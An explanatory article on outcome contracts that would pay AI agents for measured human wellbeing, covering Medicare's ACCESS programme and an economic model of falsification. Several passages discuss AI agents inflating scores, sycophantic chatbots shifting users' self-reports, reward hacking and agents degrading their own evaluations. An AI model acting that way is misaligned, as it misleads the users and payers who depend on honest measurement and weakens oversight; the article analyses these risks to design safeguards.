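# Paying AI agents for measured human wellbeing: can the measurement be protected from manipulation?

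## What would it mean to pay an AI agent for human wellbeing?

A wellbeing contract pays a provider according to a measurement of how well people are doing. The provider might be a clinic, a charity, an AI agent or the company that operates the agent. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as sending messages, running software or moving money. Some researchers have proposed these contracts because they would give AI companies a financial reason to improve people's lives. But a provider paid this way gains from anything that raises the measurement, including things that help nobody.

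Joe Edelman, co-founder of the Meaning Alignment Institute, a non-profit research group, gave an example on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 325*). In his example, 10,000 people use the AI assistant Claude for learning or personal growth, and a third party offers Claude's maker, Anthropic, a single deal covering all of them. Anthropic earns more than it would from ordinary subscriptions if the users' outcomes are good, and less if they are poor.

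For example, suppose the operator has 10,000 users and receives a fixed $15 per user per month. It also receives $5 per user per month for each point by which the users' average life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, has risen since they joined. If the average hasn't changed, the operator receives $150,000 a month. If it has risen from 6 to 7, the operator receives $200,000.

A questionnaire or chatbot interview produces a wellbeing score for each user. The scores enter a data feed, the stream of readings on which the payment depends, and the contract applies its formula to their average to calculate the payment. Nobody at the paying end observes the users' lives directly. Unlike most suppliers, the assistant regularly talks with the people whose answers determine its operator's income.

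The contract could be an ordinary legal document, in which case staff can withhold a payment when the figures look odd. It could also be a smart contract, a program on a blockchain (a ledger shared by many computers) that holds money and pays it out automatically when its conditions are met. A smart contract cannot access information outside the blockchain by itself, so it depends on an oracle, which is the people, machines and software that report outside facts to it. For complicated work by AI agents, the oracle also has to assess quality, and *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests giving that job to an "AI judge". A survey of the field, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), lists three things that a contract relying on an outside AI tool needs to verify. Nobody must have tampered with the inputs it sent, the correct model must have run, and the model must have computed its output correctly.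 These checks would not detect a false answer from a user.

In blockchain finance, a flash loan is a loan without collateral that the borrower must repay within the same transaction, or the whole transaction is cancelled. It lets someone with almost no money control a very large sum for an instant. Attackers have used flash loans to distort a market price just before another contract made a payment based on it.

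### Who proposes it, and why

AI companies mostly charge by subscription or by the token, the small unit of text that language models read and write. Neither price depends on whether the customer benefits. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) points out that charging by the token can reward wordiness, and a subscription can reward a provider for cutting quality to save costs. Economists' usual remedy is a contract, which *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) defines as a payment scheme that ties an agent's compensation to its performance and the value it creates. The simplest version, a linear contract, pays the agent a fixed fraction of the profit. Several AI providers already promote prices tied to outcomes. But *Teaming Up with AI* warns that evaluating an AI system's work is noisy and costly, and that the evaluator is often another AI system.

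The fullest proposal to pay for wellbeing itself is the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries*, a June 2025 post by Oliver Klingefjord and Edelman. It observes that sellers charge for what is easy to count, such as hours or subscriptions, because measuring what buyers really want has cost too much. Individual consumers can't fix this because a company the size of Google has no reason to negotiate a billion separate contracts worth $20 each. Suppliers also run the dashboards that measure their own products, and tune them for growth. And a person's flourishing depends partly on family and neighbours, whom individual contracts leave out.

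Their answer is a market intermediary, an AI-run body that buys on behalf of many people, measures what they got, and pays suppliers accordingly. They illustrate its five components with car repair:

- The Assessor finds out what customers want (a car that lasts, say, more than one that looks good), then checks through interviews or performance data whether they got it.
- The Bundler groups customers with similar needs and matches them with suitable garages.
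- The Contract Builder sets a floor and a ceiling price. A garage that is sure of its work can accept a lower floor in return for a higher ceiling.
- The Central Mechanism allocates the bundles, using the garages' bids, their confidence and their past performance.
- Working Capital Financing covers the garages while they wait for outcomes to come in.

Klingefjord and Edelman point out that payment by outcome already works in some industries. Airlines buy maintenance under agreements that depend on whether the aircraft can fly when scheduled, and some health insurers pay providers according to patients' health. Medicare, the US public health insurer, is trying something similar for technology-supported care in its ACCESS programme. Klingefjord and Edelman give three conditions for such deals: the benefit is easy to quantify, assessment is cheap, and neither side knows much more than the other.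 They argue that powerful AI can now meet all three in far more markets, since an AI system can interview people about things that meters don't record.

That is plausible for cost but less convincing for the third condition. An airline and its maintenance contractor can both see whether a plane took off, but whether someone's friendships mean more to them than they did last year is mostly something only that person can report. Making the interview cheaper does not give anyone else a way to confirm the answer. A reader's comment under the post raises a separate problem, that many outcomes are outside the supplier's control. A gym, for example, cannot make its members turn up and train properly.

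The authors name gaming as a key challenge for the Assessor, and give the example of a garage that bribes customers for false reviews. As safeguards, they propose that intermediaries be audited non-profits, that several compete in each market, and that their assessment systems be open to inspection. These are mostly reasons to trust the intermediary. They do much less to stop a supplier from paying customers to lie, and suppliers can also inspect an open assessment system.

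On the podcast, Rutt pressed Edelman about the risk that AI agents negotiating holiday rentals might lie for their clients. Edelman agreed that such systems need reputation and vouching. He also said that many people are already working on chains of trust for AI agents, so his institute concentrates on finding deals that benefit both sides. That division of research is reasonable, but it leaves others to secure the measurement.

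Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) later developed an academic version of the idea in *Full-Stack Alignment*. They argue that making each AI system obey its operator is not enough if the operator's own incentives are bad. For example, a recommendation system treats a person's wish for meaningful connection as "engagement", which a company then counts as daily active users and the market as quarterly revenue. They propose "thick models of value", structured descriptions of what people care about and why, which would separate lasting values from passing impulses or addictions. In one application, market intermediaries, an AI assistant company would earn more when its users flourish by their own standards, and a fitness company would earn money for its members' lasting vitality instead of charging a membership fee.

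The paper calls thick models "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. The best-developed one is an interview method in which a language model asks people what they pay attention to when they make a hard choice. In a trial with a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value did not win. That is encouraging about legitimacy, but it doesn't show whether the answers would stay reliable once somebody's income depends on them. The paper lists as an open question how to measure things like social connection "while resisting manipulation".

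Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, come at the subject from measurement. Their preprint of August 2026 proposes a quantity called Return on Flourishing, the change in flourishing divided by the resources spent to get it:

RoF = ΔF / C

Here F combines six kinds of wellbeing (physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary) with weights that society is supposed to choose. Surveys are slow and expensive, so the authors would add behavioural and administrative records. They note that some of these records are hard to interpret, because a rise in the use of support services can mean that people are doing worse or that help has become easier to get.

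They also propose putting flourishing into what AI systems optimise. A company that now maximises profit or engagement (Π) would instead maximise αΠ + βF, where F is flourishing and β approaches 1 as AI makes goods abundant. This goes further than a contract with a company, because the measurement would shape the AI system's own behaviour. But they say their measure is not ready to serve by itself as an AI system's reward. Nobody has calibrated the weights or run a field trial. They want a decision aid with guardrails, so that a project fails if any important dimension falls below an agreed threshold or any group suffers an unacceptable loss, however good the total. These guardrails stop a gain in one place from hiding a loss in another, but they assume that the measurements have not been manipulated.

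### What anyone has built so far

The Meaning Alignment Institute planned to try its intermediary on 200 people in the summer of 2025. The AI would learn what was missing from participants' social lives, then match them with outings, events and venues and route payments to the organisers. The institute's funding page, *AI-driven market alternatives for a post-AGI world*, describes what looks like the same trial or a closely related one. That trial would start with groups of 12 to 20 people, followed by a test in which the AI would allocate $20,000 among 200 participants, with their ordinary spending as the comparison. According to a later note on the page, the project had its funding and was "well underway".

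In August 2025 the Meaning Alignment Institute was still recruiting early testers for an app that suggests activities to do with a friend. *Looking for testers for a Social App* says a contracting system would come once the app worked well. The institute does not appear to have published any results since, and it is unclear whether the 200-person test ever ran.

Even a successful pilot would have left the main question open, because the AI would have paid event organisers rather than earning money itself. The incentive to cheat would also have been small, since $20,000 among 200 people is $100 each. The institute also warns on its funding page that a pool of 200 would not include the "bad actors, system-gamers, arbitrageurs" who could make the idea fail at a larger scale.

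No smart contract in public use seems to pay AI agents for verified human wellbeing either, though a small or private one could easily go unnoticed. *AgentCity* (2026) describes a way to pay them for other work, using smart contracts that hold a budget, block each step until someone has verified the previous one, and then release the reward. Separate regulatory agents inspect the results so that agents don't score themselves. But they verify whether a task was done, and a person's life doesn't leave the kind of records that software leaves of completed tasks. Agents can already handle the trading. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents haggled over people's goods and closed sales without going back to the owners for approval.

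So there is no track record, and the evidence has to come from systems that share some parts of a wellbeing contract. For years, lending programs on blockchains have paid out automatically based on data feeds that thieves try to corrupt. Prediction markets pay out based on reported events. Aid and health programmes have paid people for results, including some that only a patient or a household could confirm. Researchers have also tested what AI agents do when they are working toward a score. How much of this evidence applies to a wellbeing contract depends on which part of the contract is under attack.

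### Three ways to raise a score

Go back to the assistant with 10,000 users and suppose their average rises by one point, so the operator collects its $50,000 bonus. The rise can have three sources:

measured rise = H + D + F

H is the improvement the assistant caused. D is the change that would have happened without it. F is falsification, which means raising the reported measurement without improving what it is meant to measure. (This F is unrelated to the F in Return on Flourishing.) The payment formula uses only the sum of the three. If H is 0.2, D is 0.5 and F is 0.3, then $10,000 of the $50,000 bonus paid for the assistant's help, and the other $40,000 paid for falsification and change that would have happened anyway.

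A provider can increase D by choosing its users. Many people who have just lost a job or ended a relationship will feel better in a year whatever anyone does, while people with a long illness may not. A provider that signs up the first group and avoids the second will accurately report large improvements that it didn't cause, and the people it turned away may have needed help most.

The standard defence is to measure a comparison group of similar people who did not get the assistant and subtract their change from the users' change. Ruan and colleagues' first condition for approving a project is a positive return relative to what would have happened otherwise. But their expanded formula, (F at the end − F at the start) / cost, measures only the change from before to after, so a contract that used it unchanged would count all of D as success. In their worked example, however, a company introduces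 AI across about 2,000 jobs in stages over twelve months, and the units still waiting for it serve as the comparison group.

Comparison groups do not remove falsification. If a garage bribes its own customers and nobody bribes the customers in the comparison group, subtracting the comparison group's result leaves the full effect of the bribes in the score, where it is indistinguishable from real help. Detecting this requires checking the readings themselves.

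An AI assistant also makes it harder to tell helping from falsifying, because it can change what people say about their lives just by talking to them. Ruan and colleagues cite an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) that assigned people to more or less sycophantic chatbots for three weeks. Those with the more sycophantic chatbots ended up less satisfied with their in-person social contact and more likely to return to the chatbot. A questionnaire only about the chatbot could have missed this harm. An assistant that talks a user into rating an unchanged life more highly is falsifying the rating, even if the user answers sincerely. But a good therapist also changes how people see an unchanged situation, and most of us would call that help. Edelman and colleagues raise the same problem for AI systems that learn people's values through long conversations. They see no clear way to tell whether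 such a system has understood a satisfied user well or subtly manipulated them.

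## How is wellbeing measured when money depends on it?

ACCESS, a Medicare programme that began on 5 July 2026, is probably the closest thing to a wellbeing contract now running on a large scale. It pays technology companies and clinics to look after people with long-term conditions, and part of the money depends on whether the patients get better. Patients with depression or anxiety count as better if they score lower on questionnaires they fill in themselves.

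ACCESS pays organisations, not AI agents, and uses no blockchain. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, calculates the payments and can withhold or recover them. Each organisation must enrol in Medicare and appoint a physician to oversee care, according to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*.

But AI does much of the work at some of these organisations. Fierce Healthcare's *A deeper dive into the ACCESS Model* lists participants including Doctronic, a startup that offers an AI doctor, and Pair Team, whose chief executive wants to give everyone "an AI care manager and AI companion". Most of the first 150 or so organisations had never served Medicare patients, according to PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in long-term care. *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume* (Payerchin, 2026) reports that by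 September CMS had accepted 160 organisations and private insurers covering 165 million Americans had pledged to adopt similar payments. So the design may spread well beyond Medicare.

### How the payments work

CMS sorts patients into four tracks, each with a maximum annual payment per patient. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets these amounts until the end of 2027:

| Track | First year | Follow-on year |
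|---|---|---|
| Early heart, kidney and metabolic conditions, such as high blood pressure | $360 | $180 |
| More advanced ones, such as diabetes and kidney disease | $420 | $210 |
| Chronic muscle and joint pain | $180 | None |
| Depression and anxiety ("behavioural health") | $180 | $90 |

*CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that four more tracks will open in spring 2027 for heart failure, chronic lung disease, substance use disorders and quitting tobacco.

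Medicare pays 80% of each amount. The patient owes the other 20%, although an organisation may waive it for everyone. CMS pays its share in monthly instalments until they add up to half the year's total, and withholds the rest until the patient's 12 months are over. The organisation then receives all the withheld money if at least 50% of its patients have met every target that applies to them.

Meeting only some of the targets doesn't count as success. A patient whose depression improves but whose anxiety gets worse may well count as a failure for payment purposes, and a patient whose final scores are missing does count as one. Patients who quit or lose touch also stay in the calculation, which removes one reason to drop those who are doing badly.

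Under CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications*, an organisation is paid less if fewer than 50% of its patients meet their targets. CMS divides the percentage who met them by 50% and pays that fraction of the full amount. It never cuts the payment by more than half, though it can expel an organisation for poor results.

For example, suppose a company takes on 1,000 new behavioural health patients and bills for all of them for a full year. The maximum is 1,000 × $180 = $180,000. Medicare's share is $144,000, of which the company receives $72,000 in instalments while CMS withholds the other $72,000. The final payment from Medicare then depends on how many patients met all their targets:

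| Patients who met every target | Withheld money released | Total from Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| 500 or more | $72,000 | $144,000 |
| 400 | $43,200 | $115,200 |
| 300 | $14,400 | $86,400 |
| 250 or fewer | $0 | $72,000 |

Between 250 and 500 successes, each additional one earns the company $288. Successes beyond 500 earn nothing more, so a company that helps 800 people is paid the same as one that helps 500. CMS chose this 50% threshold to allow for patients who lose interest.

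These figures assume that CMS makes no deduction for duplicated care. It can deduct up to 25% if more than a tenth of an organisation's patients start similar treatment with another Medicare provider. If both deductions apply, CMS makes only the larger one.

The maximum of $180 a year is $15 a month, the same as the fixed fee in the earlier example of an assistant with 10,000 users. Only $6 of that $15 depends on results.

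### What counts as getting better

Both behavioural health targets use a patient-reported outcome measure, a standard questionnaire in which patients rate their own symptoms or abilities. The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire-9) asks patients how often in the past two weeks they have been bothered by nine problems, including low mood, little interest in doing things, poor sleep, and thoughts of being better off dead. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the total runs from 0 to 27. Clinicians usually treat 10 as the start of moderate depression.

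The GAD-7 (Generalized Anxiety Disorder-7) has seven questions about problems such as nervousness, uncontrollable worry, and irritability. It covers the same two-week period and uses the same answer choices, for a total score between 0 and 21.

A patient who starts with a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more must lower it by at least 5 points, and one who starts with a GAD-7 score of 10 or more must lower it by at least 4. Anyone who starts below 10 on either questionnaire must finish below 10 on it. Every patient in the track must meet both targets, whichever condition they came with.

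Someone who starts with 16 on the PHQ-9 depression scale and 8 on the GAD-7 anxiety scale counts as a success if their final scores are at most 11 on the PHQ-9 and 9 on the GAD-7. A PHQ-9 score of 11 still suggests moderate depression, and the anxiety score could have risen by a point. CMS describes its improvement targets as the smallest change that matters clinically, not the goal of treatment.

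For high blood pressure, the systolic reading (the higher of the two numbers) has to end below 130 mm Hg or fall by at least 15, so a patient who starts at 160 needs to reach 145. This target is stricter than the fall of 10 that CMS gave as an example when it invited applications. Patients in the two heart and kidney tracks also have a weight target, and some have targets for cholesterol or blood sugar.

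CMS measures improvement from each person's starting point so that organisations have less reason to avoid the sickest patients. An organisation also can't exclude a whole condition from a track it joins. These rules are a good defence against choosing easy patients, one of the three ways to raise a score. But measuring from a starting point makes the first reading as important as the last, and the organisation submits both.

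The readings in between don't affect the size of the payment. Organisations must send new values roughly every three months to keep billing, but CMS uses them only for monitoring, audits and evaluation. If a patient's depression score was 17 for three quarters in a row and then 9 at the end, an auditor could start by checking the final score.

CMS originally wanted final results from the end of the year, even for patients who had reached their targets earlier, to make sure that the improvement lasted. Organisations may now file final scores for depression, anxiety and pain up to 180 days early, and a success still counts if the patient later relapses. Depression often comes and goes, so a score from the seventh month may be a poor guide to how the person is doing in the twelfth.

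### Who produces each reading?

ACCESS uses several kinds of evidence about patients, and they differ in how much the organisation can influence them:

| Kind of reading | Who produces it | Who passes it on | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire on mood or pain | The patient | The organisation, which also runs the questionnaire | CMS can inspect the form and the records, but only the patient knows the feeling |
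| Weight from a home scale | The patient | The organisation | Any clinic with a scale |
| Connected blood pressure cuff | A device on the patient's arm | The device, then the organisation | CMS, from device logs, or any clinician, with a new reading |
| Laboratory result | Usually a laboratory | The organisation, sometimes from a shared medical records network | CMS, from the laboratory's records, or another laboratory, with a new sample |
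| Administrative record, such as a Medicare bill | The doctor or hospital that bills | The same doctor or hospital, directly to Medicare | CMS, by comparing it with medical records |

Measures that are more independent of the organisation give less information about how the patient feels. Medicare bills are the clearest example. Doctors outside the programme submit them for their own reasons, without the ACCESS organisation's involvement, but the bills show only that someone received treatment. CMS uses them to look for duplicated care and to evaluate the programme's costs, not to decide whether a patient has improved.

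CMS requires patients to measure their blood pressure with a validated upper-arm cuff that transmits each reading with a time stamp and a verifiable source. Nobody may type in the readings. Each submission must report the average of at least three readings taken within the 15 days before it. For blood tests, CMS accepts results from accredited laboratories, approved testing devices and the networks through which hospitals share records.

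Weight and questionnaire answers are the only self-reported values that count toward payment. CMS lets patients weigh themselves at home and report the result, but the organisation has to record whether the weight came from the patient or a clinic.

CMS protects the questionnaires mainly by controlling how patients see them. Organisations may not change the wording, question order or layout, or preselect any answer. They must let patients go back to an earlier screen, and CMS will ask for screenshots of the version patients use. These rules should stop a company from redesigning a form to make cheerful answers more likely.

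It does not address anything that influences patients before they open the form. If months of talking to an AI companion had changed a patient's answers but not their wellbeing, the form would still look perfect. This is the main weakness of the behavioural health track as a model for wellbeing contracts, because all of the track's outcome payments depend on answers that patients give to the organisation being paid.

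At the end of treatment, patients in the behavioural health and pain tracks also rate their overall change on a scale from 1 ("very much improved") to 7 ("very much worse"). The organisation has to submit this rating to CMS, but its payment doesn't depend on what the rating is. CMS plans to use the ratings to check whether, for example, a 5-point fall on the PHQ-9 is meaningful to patients. The ratings could also reveal an organisation whose patients keep meeting their targets while reporting no change. This is a weak check, though, because the same patient gives both answers through the same organisation.

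CMS also gives organisations a financial reason to report that a patient doesn't qualify. An organisation may enrol a patient who only reports a diagnosis of high blood pressure, but the diagnosis can be wrong because some people's blood pressure rises only when a doctor measures it. If home readings show that the patient doesn't have high blood pressure, and nothing else qualifies them, they must leave. An organisation that submits those readings may keep up to two months of payments, while one that doesn't must return everything. This rule depends on being able to check the diagnosis with a blood pressure cuff, and there is no comparable check for a depression score.

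The remaining protection is auditing, which CMS can do at random or when an organisation's data look odd. It can demand device logs and take back money for values that the organisation cannot substantiate. Substantiating a blood pressure value means showing that a real cuff took the reading. For a questionnaire, the organisation only has to show that the patient gave the answers, not that the answers were true.

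### Would the patients have recovered anyway?

The psychiatrist Robert Trestman chairs an American Psychiatric Association council that advised on the ACCESS programme's mental health measures. He told Rebernik (2026), in *Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services to Launch Landmark ACCESS Program*, that conditions such as depression can clear up on their own within the treatment period for a significant share of patients. That would make it hard to tell real benefit from "a massive placebo effect".

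Enrolment probably adds to the problem. A patient needs a score of at least 10 on one of the questionnaires to enter the behavioural health track at the full rate, and people tend to look for help when they feel worst. Many of their scores would fall by the next reading even without treatment.

The payment formula doesn't adjust for this. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 patients in the example would have met their targets without help. A company that did nothing useful would collect the guaranteed $72,000 plus $14,400 for recoveries it didn't cause, a total of $86,400.

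CMS plans to find out how much of the improvement is real. In the first year, it will randomly assign about 10% of the people who try to join a track to a control group. People in the control group keep all their ordinary Medicare benefits but can't enter that track for 12 months. Independent evaluators will compare the two groups using Medicare bills, surveys and other data. CMS may later change the 10% share, or drop the control group if it no longer needs one.

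This is a strong design for judging the programme as a whole, but it doesn't correct what any single company earns, because CMS bases payment on the company's own patients and doesn't subtract the control group's recoveries. Trestman also doubts that there will be enough data to show which of the many technologies work. With some 160 organisations, a control group of a tenth of the applicants provides few comparisons for each.

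Robert Longyear, a health policy consultant who co-founded a remote monitoring company, raised self-selection with Rebernik. Patients who sign up may already be more comfortable with health apps or more active in looking after themselves. Random assignment in the evaluation deals with part of this, since everyone in the control group also tried to sign up. But the results may not apply to people who would never sign up, and an organisation that attracts motivated patients will reach its targets more easily.

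### Low payments, and no results yet

Most of the published criticism has been about money. Two large digital health companies, Omada Health and Hinge Health, chose not to apply. Omada's president told Fierce Healthcare that the payments don't cover the cost of good care. After the launch, an executive at a Minnesota mental health provider made the same complaint in *'The economics just don't work'* (Becker's Behavioral Health).

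Others think the rates are low for a good reason. Brandon Ballinger, who co-founded an AI-based heart health startup, told Fierce Healthcare that companies should "stop whining" and deliver care more efficiently. He thinks Medicare has set prices low enough that companies have to use software instead of just hiring more staff. If he is right, ACCESS will increasingly test AI care, and Trestman's worry about safety becomes more pressing. Trestman argues that the programme skips validation and makes patients "beta testers" for unproven technology.

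At most $72 a year per behavioural health patient depends on results, so the gain from any one false score is small. But software can serve very large numbers of people, and a company with 100,000 such patients would have up to $7.2 million a year at stake. Low rates also leave little money for checking the scores. Having someone independent phone every patient to repeat the questionnaires could easily use up a good part of the $72.

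It is too early to know whether any of this has gone wrong. In November 2026 CMS was still posting letters to tell patients that the programme exists, according to *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026), a notice from NCPA, a pharmacists' trade group that runs its own ACCESS scheme. No outcome results, audits or repayments appear to be public. Under the reporting rules, organisations can't file the first final scores for depression and anxiety until January 2027. CMS will settle the withheld money in half-yearly batches after patients complete their 12 months, so the first decisions can't come before the second half of 2027.

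## Why does paying for a measurement reward falsifying it?

ACCESS has no results yet, but economists have studied contracts like these for decades, and a small model reproduces much of what they found.

Suppose an agent can raise a score by e points of real improvement and m points of falsification. The payer sees only the total and pays b for each point. Real improvement costs the agent re²/2 and falsification costs it fm²/2, where r and f set how expensive each is. Because of the squares, each extra point of either kind costs more than the last, which is realistic if the agent starts with the people who are easiest to help and the readings that are easiest to falsify. The agent also expects to lose k in penalties for each false point.

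profit = b(e + m) − re²/2 − fm²/2 − km

The agent keeps helping until a little more help would cost as much as it earns, which happens when re = b. It keeps falsifying until fm + k = b. So:

e = b / r

m = (b − k) / f, or 0 once k reaches b

In the earlier breakdown of a measured rise, e is H and m is F. Whatever the agent does, it receives the same payment for D, the change that would have happened anyway, so D doesn't affect its choice of e or m.

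Let b = 10, r = 5 and f = 2:

| | No penalty | k = 8 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement (e) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Falsification (m) | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Payment | 70 | 30 | 20 |
| Agent's profit | 35 | 11 | 10 |
| Payment per real point | 35 | 15 | 10 |

Without penalties, five of the seven points are false. The penalty saves the payer a lot of money without reducing the help.

The size of k depends on the chance of detection and the fine. *Generative AI and Information Asymmetry* (2025) uses a similar set-up, in which an agent pays to distort a signal and risks a fine, and concludes that high enough penalties can deter manipulation entirely. But the penalties may have to be very high. If the payer detects one false point in ten, it needs a fine of 80 per false point to make k equal 8, which is eight times what the point earned.

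Taking back the money deters falsification much less. At the same detection rate, recovering only the 10 the payer spent makes k equal 1, and the agent still falsifies 4.5 points. Repayment alone can't remove the incentive unless the payer catches every case, so CMS's power to recover money for unsubstantiated values would be too weak by itself.

### Higher pay buys more of both

If the payer doubles b to 20 and there are no penalties, real improvement rises from 2 to 4 and falsification from 5 to 10. The false share of the score stays at five-sevenths, because without penalties it is always r / (r + f).

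If the penalty is fixed, the share of measured improvement that is false grows with the pay. With a penalty of k = 8, doubling the pay b from 10 to 20 raises real improvement from 2 to 4 but falsification from 1 to 6, so the false share rises from a third to 60%. A penalty that works in a small pilot may fail when the contract pays much more.

The false share also grows as falsifying gets cheaper relative to helping. With no penalties and r still at 5, cutting f from 2 to 1 raises the false share from 71% to 83%, and cutting f to 0.5 raises the share to 91%. If AI made helping and falsifying cheaper by the same proportion, the share wouldn't change, though there would be more of both.

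Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give a reason to expect worse. They argue that AI is quickly driving down the cost of any work that a metric can capture, while checking the work still takes scarce human time. They call output that satisfies the metric but not the person "counterfeit utility". In the model, f would fall and k would be hard to raise. They also doubt that AI can do the checking, since an AI checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks. I expect shared blind spots to matter less for a blood pressure log than for a conversation about loneliness.

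### Real help can fall too

In the model, falsification wastes money but leaves real improvement at 2 points, because each has its own cost. An agent with limited time or computing power has to divide its effort between them. If it can produce only 4 points in total, about 1.1 are real and 2.9 are false, so the opportunity to falsify cuts real improvement by more than 40%.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied incentives for an agent whose tasks compete for attention. Their main example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and instead drill pupils on whatever the test covered. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can be the best contract, even when one task can be measured well. The incentive on that task should be weaker when the agent's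 other tasks are harder to measure.

Most of this concerns neglect, but their model also covers measures that an agent can change through "manipulation of accounting figures". They mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her pupils test answers to improve her performance rating. They also note that restricting what an agent may do can substitute for paying it to behave well. For a wellbeing contract, that could mean keeping the provider away from the questionnaire, which would make the results harder to falsify.

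Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI agents. They prove that if an evaluation covers only some of the qualities that matter, an agent that responds to it will put too little effort into the rest. They also argue that the problem grows with the number of tools an agent can use, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. If each tool and each pair adds one quality, and evaluators can check five qualities per tool, they cover 50 of 55 qualities with ten tools but only 500 of 5,050 with 100. This count probably exaggerates the danger, since many unchecked interactions may hardly matter.

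Wang and Huang also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will stop gaming an evaluation and start degrading it. The small model shows why that could be profitable. The agent makes 11 when k is 8 and 35 when k is 0, so it would spend up to 24 to remove the penalty, which is more than twice its profit under the audit.

### Why can't the payer just correct the scores?

If all agents were alike, the payer could discount the scores, because every 7 reported points would contain 2 real ones. But suppose another agent finds helping easy and falsifying hard, with r = 2 and f = 5. It produces 5 real points and 2 false ones. Both agents report 7 points and collect 70, so no formula based on the score alone can tell them apart.

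This is a case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart's original 1975 version said that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. In the example, the score matches real improvement only when nobody pays for it. Researchers who test a questionnaire on volunteers with nothing to gain learn how well it works when b is zero.

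Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, asked how much weight a decision-maker should put on data that people can inflate. In one of their examples, a search engine ranks websites whose owners differ in the quality of their sites and in their skill at gaming the rankings. The cost of gaming rises with the square of the amount of gaming, as in the model above. A weight of 1 means taking the data at face value, and 0 means ignoring them.

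In their worked example, a search engine that kept re-estimating the link between data and quality would settle on a weight of about 0.68. The best weight is lower, about 0.59, because it gives owners less reason to game the rankings and so makes the data more informative. Re-estimating the link would then give a weight of about 0.74, so the search engine has to commit to staying at 0.59.

For a wellbeing contract, this suggests paying less per point than the data seem to justify, and putting more weight on readings that are hard to manipulate. But Frankel and Kartik assume a decision-maker who wants only accurate rankings. They note that their result could reverse if the decision-maker also wants to encourage effort, which is the purpose of a wellbeing contract.

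### When one false reading changes every payment

So far the agent has falsified point by point, at a rising cost. Some feeds allow a simpler attack, because anyone who can change one figure, such as an average, changes the payment for everybody it covers. The attack is worth doing if the profit from corruption (what the false report earns the attacker) exceeds the cost of corruption (what it costs to make the feed report something false, including expected penalties).

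*STAKESURE* (2024), a paper on blockchains whose operators put up deposits they can lose, counts a system as safe if the lowest cost any attacker might face in corrupting it exceeds the highest profit any attacker might make.

The assistant's operator earns $5 per user per month for each point of improvement. Suppose it costs $200,000 to corrupt the average by one point, and the payer notices after a month. With 10,000 users, the operator earns $50,000 from the false point and loses money on the attack. With 100,000 users, it earns $500,000 for the same cost. Above 40,000 users the attack is profitable, so the feed becomes unsafe without any change in its security. Slow detection can also make the attack profitable. With 10,000 users, the operator makes money if the payer takes more than four months to notice.

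An attacker can also profit outside the contract. *STAKESURE* counts bets in other markets on the consequences of an attack as part of this profit. If several contracts use the same wellbeing average, or traders bet on the operator's share price, a payer can't calculate the profit from corruption from its own contract alone.

The cost of corrupting a measurement doesn't automatically rise with the value of doing so. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023) examines bribes to miners, who keep blockchains such as Bitcoin running. An attack becomes more valuable as the blockchain and the assets that depend on it grow, but bribery gets cheaper as the miners become more diverse, partly because each small miner bears little of the damage. Splitting the reporting of wellbeing data among many small reporters could create the same weakness.

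Fines are also limited by what the operator can pay. If the payer detects one attack in ten, a fine alone must exceed $5 million to deter an attack worth $500,000 to the operator. A small operator would go bankrupt before paying that much.

### Honest agents

The agent in the model falsifies whenever it gains by doing so, but many people don't. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) count the psychological cost of lying as a cost of falsification, along with fines and a damaged reputation. For someone who hates lying, k may be well above b even if nobody checks.

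*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that human contracts depend on law, custom, reputation and guilt to fill their gaps. No contract can cover everything, which is why payers use proxies. Someone hired to move boxes will walk around a vase in their path even though the contract never mentions vases, whereas a robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. Today's language models have learned many human norms from text, so they may do better than that robot, but only experiments can show how reliably they follow those norms when they are rewarded for a score.

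Competition also favors agents that falsify. With no penalties, an honest agent in the model scores 2 and makes a profit of 10, while a falsifying one scores 7 and makes 35. The market intermediary that Klingefjord and Edelman propose would allocate customers partly by past performance, so undetected falsifiers would get more customers. Reputation has the same problem if it is based on the scores, and it deters falsification only when somebody is likely to find out.

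An agent that is trying to help can still go wrong if scores are all it has to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies AI systems that learn from numerical rewards, and distinguishes the true reward from the one the system observes. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. If the robot is built to maximize only observed reward, it will stay there. A robot trying to maximize true reward might leave, but it can't tell whether the shower reading is wrong or the reading it gets for baking cakes is.

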